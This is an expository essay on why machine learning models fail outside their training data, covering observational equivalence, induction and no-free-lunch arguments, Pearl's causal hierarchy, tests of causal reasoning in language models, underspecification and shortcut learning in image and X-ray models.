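A few readings taken where the candidates differ clearly can do more to tell them apart than a huge number taken where they nearly agree. With $m$ readings in a strip just beyond the recorded range, where the gap between the candidates is $\varepsilon_V$, the best test is right with probability exactly $\Phi(\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon_V/2\sigma)$. Between $\pi$ and $\pi+1$, the gap between the wave and the polynomial is about 0.06, nearly 40 times the gap inside the interval. With the same noise of 0.2, about 250 readings there would identify the right curve 99 times in 100.

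The strip has to be wide enough for the candidates to separate. If the gap inside is $\varepsilon$ and the candidates move apart by at least $r$ for each unit of distance past the edge, a strip of width $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon/r$ guarantees a gap at least as large as the one inside. For a gap of 0.01 and a rate of 0.1, the width is about 0.17. Whether anyone can detect the gap then depends on the noise and the number of readings.

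Aguilar and colleagues tested the idea by choosing among four encodings of $x$ for data from the wave: the correct one, two polynomials and $x$ itself. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and scores each candidate on it, selected the correct encoding in 244 of 300 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. Scoring the encodings on data from just past the edge selected the correct one in all 300 trials.

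Cross-validation did much better than chance here, so selection can still work when models are observationally equivalent within a tolerance. Data from past the edge does not settle everything, because it only moves the edge. A longer Taylor polynomial would follow the wave to $\pi+1$ and diverge from it further on. Such data also can't always be collected in advance. A hospital can label some of its own X-rays before it uses a model, but for a forecast, the data past the edge lies in the future.

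### Hume, Goodman and the no-free-lunch theorem

Philosophers have worried about inference beyond the data since before machine learning. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies any conclusion about cases nobody has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that he considered two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, which relies on logic alone, cannot justify such a conclusion because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. A probable argument, which relies on experience, is circular because it uses the success of past inferences to support future ones, which is the step that needs justifying.

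Hume's problem applies to every prediction, including the next reading between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Observational equivalence is a narrower problem that would remain even if someone solved Hume's. The wave and the polynomial are both fixed laws, so knowing that nature follows fixed laws would not help anyone choose between them.

Nelson Goodman's riddle, from the 1950s, is closer. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, those will be blue. In the terms used above, the gap is exactly zero, and examining more emeralds before the date cannot help decide between the two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised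 learning*, conclude from the riddle that even someone who knew that past patterns would continue would not know which ones.

The polynomial is harder to dismiss than "grue", which can be called artificial because its definition mentions a date. The polynomial is smooth and has only five terms, and engineers routinely use such polynomials. A general preference for smooth or simple rules does not rule it out, but knowing that the process repeats does.

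The no-free-lunch theorem is a result about averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any rule that predicts from the previous days gets all three predictions right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right in another three, and none right in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight sequences, every rule is right half the time, including one that predicts bad oatmeal because the oatmeal has always been good.

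David Wolpert, who proved No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this result to two scientists who choose among the same algorithms in different ways, and concludes that there is no a priori reason to prefer either scientist's hypothesis.

The argument's weak point is that its average gives equal weight to all eight sequences, so after two tasty breakfasts a third is still exactly as likely as not. Using those weights already assumes that the past contains no information about the future, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert gave no good reason to adopt them. A more modest result holds without equal weights. For any fixed rule that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there are situations in which it does badly and some other rule does well.

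Aguilar and colleagues observe that the no-free-lunch theorem and their own proposition require opposite remedies. Assuming that similar cases have similar labels is enough to escape the theorem, but it does not distinguish the wave from the polynomial. Readings past $\pi$ do distinguish them, though in a world where all labellings are equally likely, extra readings would not help predict the cases still unseen.

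### Learning from stated assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also have a positive reply to the sceptical reading of the theorem. Most standard methods do not go from data alone to a conclusion. They need a second input, a set of candidate rules that the user chooses, and this set is where the user states an assumption. Empirical risk minimisation, for instance, can only choose among the rules in this set. If the set $F$ is finite and the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in $F$ by at most

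$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|}{2n}}$$

With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. By the same mathematics, a method that picked the rule with the most training errors would end up close to the worst rule in the set. So some methods are better than others, at least once someone has fixed the set of rules.

This seems a good answer to the claim that learning algorithms have no justification at all, but it leaves open whether the set contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the user's choice of set needs its own justification, and that asking for further reasons soon leads back to Hume's problem. They also say that the reply fits deep learning less well, because the method and the set of rules are hard to separate there. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, note that deep networks can fit pure noise very well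 and then fail on new samples, so a good fit to the training data does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions. The formula also applies only in-distribution, so it covers new points between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ but not $2\pi$.

### What licenses use in a new place

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, ask what could justify people in inferring that a new setting is sufficiently like the held-out data. The assumptions that all cases come from one distribution, or that some relations stay the same across many settings, are themselves claims about unobserved cases, so using them to prove the inference reliable is circular in the way Hume described.

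Spelda and Stritecky think that people can justify something weaker, namely that they are using the best method available. They rely on a strategy from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Keep a record of how well each of $m$ competing methods has done, and predict with a weighted average that gives more weight to the more successful ones. After $n$ rounds, the success rate of this average, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below that of the best single method by at most

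$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

The guarantee holds even if the world keeps changing. With ten methods, it allows a shortfall of 0.085 after 1,000 rounds, but 0.85 after ten rounds, which rules out very little. Spelda and Stritecky therefore recommend public records of how models perform in use.

That is sensible advice, but it does little to help a hospital decide whether to adopt one model. The comparison is only with the best candidate, and if all ten fail on the hospital's patients, their average fails too. The strategy also depends on learning the outcomes. Nobody can go back to check a model's reconstruction of an ancient climate, so in such cases, as Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge, people have to rely on what they know about the present.

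The best support for using a model somewhere new is often a particular fact about the subject. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who finds that a salt has a certain crystal form can conclude that all samples of it very probably do, given the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. Examining more samples would add little. Similarly, people trust Kepler's law for distant planets because they have good evidence that gravity works there as it does close to the star. For the shadow on an infant's X-ray, the relevant fact is that infants have a large thymus, which a children's radiologist could have told the developers before they trained the model.

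## Why observing does not settle what happens when one acts

Readings from just past $\pi$ can distinguish the wave from the polynomial. But some processes produce the same data wherever they are observed, and differ only in what happens when somebody intervenes. More observations cannot distinguish these processes, but an experiment often can.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a clinic records whether each patient took a supplement ($X=1$ if so, 0 if not) and whether the patient was healthy a year later ($Y=1$ or 0).

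In world A, the supplement works. Half the patients take it, for reasons unrelated to their health. A year later, 80 per cent of those who take it are healthy, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't.

In world B the supplement does nothing. A hidden variable $U$, say whether the patient is rich, is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the other half. Rich patients always buy the supplement and poor patients never do. Money also affects health, so 80 per cent of rich patients and 20 per cent of poor patients are healthy a year later, whether or not they take the supplement.

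In either world, 1,000 patients would produce roughly this record:

| | Healthy | Not healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Took the supplement | 400 | 100 |
| Did not take it | 100 | 400 |

So $P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)=0.8$ and $P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}0)=0.2$ in both. Now suppose the clinic gives the supplement to everyone, which statisticians write as $do(X{=}1)$. In world A, 80 per cent of patients will be healthy. In world B nobody has become any richer, so the figure is an average over rich and poor:

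$$P_B(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))=0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$$

A million more rows would not help the clinic find out which world it is in. A held-out test would not help either, because the rule "healthy if they took it" is right for 80 per cent of patients in both worlds. Giving the supplement to 100 patients picked at random would very probably show which world the clinic is in, because about 80 of them would be healthy in world A and about 50 in world B.

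### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. Association concerns what seeing $X$ tells us about $Y$, intervention concerns what happens to $Y$ if someone sets $X$, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if $X$ had been different. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of aspirin. Whether an aspirin will cure my headache is a question about an intervention, while whether the aspirin cured yesterday's headache is a question about a counterfactual. Training a classifier on labelled X-rays belongs to the level of association. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits, programs that try options and learn from the results, at the level of intervention.

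We can use a structural causal model to answer questions at all three levels. It consists of background variables whose causes we don't model, the variables of interest, a function for each variable of interest that computes it from the others and the background, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Running the functions produces the observed data. An intervention replaces one function with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. In world B, $do(X{=}1)$ replaces "$X$ copies $U$" with "$X$ is 1", and $Y$ still depends on $U$. For a counterfactual, we keep one patient's background values and run the functions twice, with and without the intervention.

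Someone who relies on observation can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are resistant to a disease. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and 95 per cent of them do. Doctors give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and to 10 per cent of the others. On the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients survive, as do 30 per cent of the others. Because most of the patients who get the drug are resistant, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. But if everyone took the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one took it.

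If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent of patients would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to nobody. The drug looks excellent in the hospital's records, where 74 per cent of treated patients survived and 32 per cent of untreated ones, because the doctors mostly chose the patients it helps.

Even experiments leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients survive, with or without a treatment. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. The trial results would be the same. If a treated patient dies, a court may want to know whether the treatment was to blame, which it was only in the second case. As Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), nobody can re-run the experiment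 on the same people without the treatment.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues say that a level collapses to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, correlations alone would determine the effect of every action. They prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that the levels almost never collapse.

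"Almost always" here means that the models in which any level collapses have measure zero. A causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability zero of being one of them. If the possible models are pictured as points in a square, these models are like a line across it. The line contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart thrown at random at the square has probability zero of landing exactly on it.

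The word "almost" is unnecessary for the step from association to intervention, because for every causal model there is another that produces the same observations but predicts a different effect for some action. When the variables are related, a single hidden cause can produce the whole pattern in the second model, as it does in world B for the pattern in world A. The exceptions occur only in the step from intervention to counterfactuals, for instance when the model contains no randomness.

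The theorem leaves room for learning about causes from records with the help of assumptions. In the drug example, suppose the records include blood pressure, and the analyst knows that doctors relied on nothing else connected with survival. All the treated patients with high blood pressure survived, as did 1.6 per cent of the treated patients without it. Weighting these rates by how common high blood pressure is among all patients, at 23.75 per cent, gives the right answer for treating everyone:

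$$0.2375\times1+0.7625\times0.016\approx0.25$$

The knowledge about the doctors is essential. Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a model in which the drug has no effect on anyone but which produces the same records, including the blood pressures.

Researchers often base such assumptions on their knowledge of the subject. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that they sometimes justify an assumption instead by saying that it excludes only a set of models of measure zero. That seems a weaker reason, because real systems are not drawn at random from the possible models. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature however hard the boiler has to work, so recorded data would show no relation between the boiler's output and the temperature, even though the boiler heats the room. Engineers design this exact cancellation on purpose, although the models that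 have it form a set of measure zero.

### New settings as interventions

The difference between observing and acting matters for distribution shift because many changes of setting are interventions on the process that generates the data. A hospital that decides to give the drug to everyone replaces the function that determined who got it. A model trained on the old records would predict that 74 per cent of treated patients survive, but 25 per cent now do. A hospital that takes everyone's blood at 4 am also intervenes, by fixing an hour that doctors used to choose. A well-known model of deaths from pneumonia made a related mistake by predicting lower risk for patients with asthma, who had done well because they received intensive care.

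The causal structure also determines what kind of shift an intervention produces. Suppose the clinic starts assigning the supplement by coin toss. In world A, the rule "healthy if they took it" remains right for 80 per cent of patients, and if the clinic treats more people than before, this is covariate shift. In world B, the coin toss breaks the link between $X$ and $Y$, so the rule is right only half the time. This is concept shift. The clinic cannot tell from its records which of these will happen unless it has further information, for instance from several clinics with different habits.

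*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents shifts as interventions on a causal model and builds a method for planning under uncertainty on this basis. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that some shifts do not fit this approach naturally, such as changes in how cases are selected and the appearance of entirely new variables.

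### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt asked whether a system could cope with many shifts without knowing about causes, perhaps thanks to some other inductive bias. They proved that it could not, under these conditions:

- The agent makes a decision that does not itself change the environment, as in diagnosis or classification. (*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a follow-up that covers decisions which do.)
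- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, so at least some shifts call for a different decision.
- The agent is good at the task after every "local" intervention on any variable in the environment, including those it cannot observe, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention fixes a variable or transforms its value without regard to the others.
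- The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no retraining. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.

If the agent always decides optimally, then for all such problems except a set of measure zero, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that affects its payoff. If its average payoff falls slightly short of the best possible, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. This model may omit weak causal links.

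The two worlds illustrate the idea of the proof. An agent bets at even odds on whether $Y$ will be 1. An experimenter announces that they will set $X$ to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise set $Y$ to 0. The probability that $Y=1$ is then $0.8p$ in world A and $0.5p$ in world B. A good agent in world A starts betting on 1 when $p$ passes 0.625, while in world B it never has a reason to. Anyone who sees the agent switch at 0.625 can calculate that $P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))$ is $0.5/0.625=0.8$. With enough mixtures of this kind, an observer can work out the rest of the model.

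"Learned a causal model" therefore means that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The system need not contain anything like a causal diagram. The requirement that the agent cope with every local intervention is also very strong. A hospital's model encounters only a few shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge. So a good result at one new hospital, such as the X-ray network's in Hanoi, is poor evidence that a model has learned much about causes.

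The theorem does not imply that training produces such knowledge. Richens and Everitt use it to show that if the training data fit several causal models, no learning method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts. This strengthens the argument's second premise, since even a complete record of what people observed is not enough for this kind of robustness.

### New goals in the same environment

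*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a companion result about agents that face new goals instead of new environments. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

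Anyone who can question such an agent can recover the probabilities of the environment. They offer it a choice between two goals and note which it pursues, since a competent agent will usually go for the more achievable one. If the true probability that an action leads to a certain state is $P$, the error in the recovered value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent can handle 51 sub-goals in a row, and 0.03 if it can handle 501. No such bound holds for an agent that pursues only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect at these goals even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities.

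They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully observe.

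An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two variables always change together. The agent can plan well in its usual environment without knowing which variable drives the other, but it needs to know this once somebody holds one of them fixed. So an agent may have an accurate model of its usual environment and still make mistakes after an intervention.

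### Do language models only repeat causal claims?

Some researchers think these results mean that models trained on recorded data cannot reason causally. Fokoué (2026) writes in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that a system that learns only from observational data, as nearly all large language models do, is "provably restricted to Level 1 inference", meaning association.

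Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), who are themselves sceptical about language models, give the best reply in *Causal Parrots*. They describe a loophole in the hierarchy theorem, which is that observational data can contain causal facts. A table of altitudes and temperatures does not by itself show which affects the other, but a reader can learn from an encyclopedia article that temperature falls as you climb. A reader could also learn whether they were in world A or B from a sentence reporting a randomised trial of the supplement. The theorem limits what a learner can infer about $X$ and $Y$ from observations of $X$ and $Y$, but a learner can also read about an experiment on them, so Fokoué's conclusion doesn't follow for language models.

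Zečević and colleagues nevertheless call the models parrots. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it is repeating a causal statement from its training text or exploiting correlations among such statements. Text also contains false causal claims, which would explain why the answers are sometimes wrong. Both sides can therefore agree that text contains information about interventions. They disagree about whether models can use it to answer questions that nobody has answered in print, and settling this requires tests.

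The best-known test is CLadder, a program from 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels, with the causal graph and the probabilities stated in words. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90 per cent. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 87 per cent using only superficial features of the text. Many questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. When the researchers removed the causal graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the questions no longer had a definite answer.

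Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. That is plausible, but the results mainly show that CLadder cannot distinguish reasoning from pattern matching, since a model that could reason might also compare the two probabilities when a question gave it no other basis for an answer.

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in CLadder questions with placeholders and left the causal structure unchanged. In five small models, average accuracy on questions about interventions fell from 61.8 to 54.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on questions about association did not fall. Nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average on the intervention questions. This fits the parrot hypothesis, but the larger models had to answer without writing out any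 reasoning, which makes a task that involves calculation much harder.

*METER* (2026) found that irrelevant facts easily distracted models looking for causes in a passage, and that on harder causal questions the models' answers often departed from what the passage said. By contrast, *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) found preliminary evidence that small models trained on artificial data can produce counterfactual versions of a story. The training data contained no natural language, so these models could not have been repeating causal statements from text.

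The most informative test lets models run experiments. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built simulated systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards, each with a hidden causal model. In one set of tasks, models were told which effect or decision they would be asked about and could request observations or interventions before answering. On the main questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94 per cent of the time, against 49 per cent on a larger set of similar tasks where it had to guess without data. On simpler questions about effects and probabilities, nine of 17 models scored at least 96 per cent in their best set-up. These results are hard to explain as the recitation of memorised text.

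The models did much worse when they had to decide what to investigate. In another set of tasks, a system's output had dropped, and the model had 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal role of each control at random, so the models could not rely on general knowledge. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fixed the system in 53 per cent of cases, and in 43 per cent it also explained the fault correctly. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed the system almost as often, in 51 per cent of cases.

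Across all the models, an agent that had tried a working remedy recommended it 95 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tested the right controls in the right direction in about 90 per cent of cases, but they tried a remedy that worked in only about half of their investigations. Most of their failed investigations lacked a second control or the right dose.

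## How training picks shortcuts that fail in new places

The argument's third premise is that when many rules fit the recorded data, training picks among them by criteria other than truth. This matters because data that fit many possible worlds would do little harm if training usually found the right rule anyway. Sometimes the choice depends on chance, such as the random numbers a network starts from. In other cases, training consistently favours a feature that predicts well in the recorded data but badly elsewhere.

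### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines the role of chance in training. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

Underspecification differs from both overfitting and distribution shift. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training examples, so it does worse on an ordinary held-out test, whereas the models from an underspecified procedure all pass that test. If distribution shift alone explained a failure, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. When they fail differently, the training procedure had not determined how they would behave on the new cases.

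The simplest example in the paper is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. If $S$ of a population of $N$ are still susceptible, the number infected, $I$, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D}$$

At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of about $\beta-1/D$. We can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day, so infections double about once a week. The early counts would fit people being infectious for one day, with $\beta=1.1$, or for 20 days, with $\beta=0.15$. In a city of a million people, about 4,300 would be infected at the peak in the first scenario and about 300,000 in the second.

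D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early case counts. The forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program happened to start. Epidemiologists who advise governments avoid the problem by adding other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus.

### Fifty networks that differ by a random number

The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one pretrained starting point. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, severely degraded versions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the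 standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies' scores varied ten or twenty times as much on some of the degraded images as on ordinary ones. Scores on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do best on degraded ones, because the correlations between the two sets of scores were too weak to distinguish from zero.

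The average ResNet lost 56 percentage points on pixelated images, while copies trained with different random seeds differed by only a few points. Chance in training explains the small differences between copies, but the main reason they all did badly must be something they shared, such as the training photographs or the design of the network.

The medical results are weaker. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease were trained on images from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, their AUROCs varied more than on the standard test set, and by more than the smaller number of images would explain. Two copies whose predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the first four types differed clearly in reliability on the fifth. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also differed in accuracy on patients with the same skin type. For one of the four skin types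 tested, the variation was larger than chance would easily produce ($p=0.03$), but one such result in four tests is weak evidence.

Even linear models can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic markers. Many markers are near-duplicates, so the researchers could swap one for another with little effect on accuracy among British participants. The models' ranking on British participants barely predicted their ranking on other participants, with a correlation of 0.135.

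The random seed can affect how much a language model relies on a stereotype. In one study, researchers used different seeds to make 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then measured how strongly each version linked "she" or "he" to particular jobs, and compared this with the real share of women in those jobs. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions.

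### Why a shortcut can beat a reliable feature

A rule that resolves "she" by matching it to the job a woman is more likely to have is a shortcut. It predicts well on the training distribution by using a feature unrelated to the intended task, and it fails when that feature no longer predicts the right answer. D'Amour and colleagues credit Robert Geirhos and colleagues with observing in 2020 that many rules can do well on held-out data, but only some match the intended solution.

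Some shortcuts are necessary for the best possible held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on held-out photographs. Changing the random seed won't fix this, because using the shortcut raises the test score.

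It is harder to explain why models use a shortcut when a reliable feature would be enough. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines this with a well-known example. Suppose that most cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, but the animal's shape always reveals which it is. A classifier could label every photograph correctly from shape alone. The paper identifies two reasons why training still leads it to use the background.

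The first, which they call geometric skew, concerns the size of the weights. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "cow" if the total is positive. Gradient descent is the usual method of adjusting the weights. With long enough training, it approaches the classifier with the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers found that the weights had to be larger to separate more examples. They suspect this is because larger sets contain more odd cases.

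Now suppose that 900 of 1,000 animals stand on their usual background and 100 do not. To separate all 1,000 by shape takes large weights. If the classifier uses the background for the 900, its shape weights only have to be large enough for the other 100, and the total comes out smaller. Let $r$ be the size of the shape weights needed for the 100, divided by the size needed for all 1,000, and let the background feature be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. In simplified form, the theorem that Nagarajan and colleagues prove puts the weight on the background, $w_{\text{sp}}$, in the range

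$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r=0.04$, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, so a cow that only just reached the required score of 1 is classified as a camel. If $r=0.95$, the weight is at most about 0.05 and the background hardly affects the score.

The second reason, statistical skew, is that training is very slow to correct an early reliance on the background. At the start, every example pulls on the weights equally. If 90 per cent of the animals stand on their usual background, the pull towards using the background is $0.9-0.1=0.8$ times as strong as the pull towards using the shape. As the classifier gets the examples right, their pull fades, so the weights change more slowly.

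The simplest case, in which the shape is also a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, shows how slowly the model's reliance on the background fades. Let $p$ be the share of animals on their usual background. Under the exponential loss that the researchers analyse, the weight on the background settles at $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.1 for $p=0.9$. The weight on the shape keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time. After 1,000 units of time, the background has about 17 per cent as much weight as the shape, and after a million units it still has 8 per cent. That much reliance could cause errors on backgrounds more extreme than any in training, though it would not on ordinary grass and sand.

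To isolate the second effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one in which a misleading feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new cases to separate, so the geometry stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the misleading feature.

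Both theorems are about linear classifiers, and deep networks have further ways to fail. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test photograph was tinted green. Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, in *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, removed every misleading correlation they could think of from a dataset, and their classifiers still did worse on new distributions than on the original one. Shortcuts are therefore only part of the reason models fail in new places.

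### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Hospitals differ in how often they see a disease, so a model can partly predict the disease by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. In the 2018 data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. On an equal mix of chest X-rays from the two, a model that recognised only the hospital would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 for pneumonia. This shortcut would not help it detect pneumonia at a third hospital. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts.

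Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays and can also serve as a shortcut for a model. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026), a study of shortcuts in a medical image model, cites an earlier result for a network trained on NIH X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The held-out average hides this difference, and a diagnosis is most useful for the patients without a drain. The paper also cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections, which found that no network design was consistently robust and attributed the failures more to the datasets than to the designs.

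One disease can also act as a shortcut for another. Many X-ray models learn to recognise a dozen or more conditions at once, and ill patients often have several. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits real X-rays, so researchers can change one condition and see how the model's answers about the others change. The results suggest that leading models may use such links between conditions. When the researchers added edited X-rays to the training data, the models relied less on the links and became better at telling X-rays with a condition from those without it, in internal tests and on two outside collections. Unlike the ink on the skin photographs, these shortcuts were apparently not needed for a good held-out score, and ordinary training had missed a better rule.

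### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on data from a different source. On most of the datasets they tried, models that did better on the held-out data also tended to do better on the data from the other source. This is evidence against the idea that training often picks shortcuts that fail in new places, because then the models with the best held-out scores should often do badly there.

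They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, so that a rise from 84 to 98 per cent covers about the same distance as one from 50 to 84. On this scale the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.996$) among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 98.4 per cent among 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. More training data of the same kind, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

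Models usually lost accuracy in the new setting, but the loss was predictable, and the model that was more accurate in the original setting was nearly always more accurate in the new one. Later work broadly agrees. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually worsening conditions such as weather, larger models held up better, but their higher ordinary accuracy explained the advantage. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats the relation between accuracy in the two settings as so well established in language models that its method subtracts it before looking for anything else.

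This seems compatible with what D'Amour and colleagues found. A line through models with widely different accuracies can fit very well even if the models at any one point on it are scattered by a few percentage points, and the 50 ResNets all had about the same held-out accuracy. Held-out accuracy is therefore a good guide when one model is much better than another, but a poor one for choosing among models that are about equally good, as buyers often must.

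In some datasets, there is also no clear linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy in new places. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue slides on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95 per cent held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on these slides. For 63 wildlife classifiers trained from scratch, a linear fit between held-out accuracy and accuracy on photographs from new camera locations had an $R^2$ of only 0.536.

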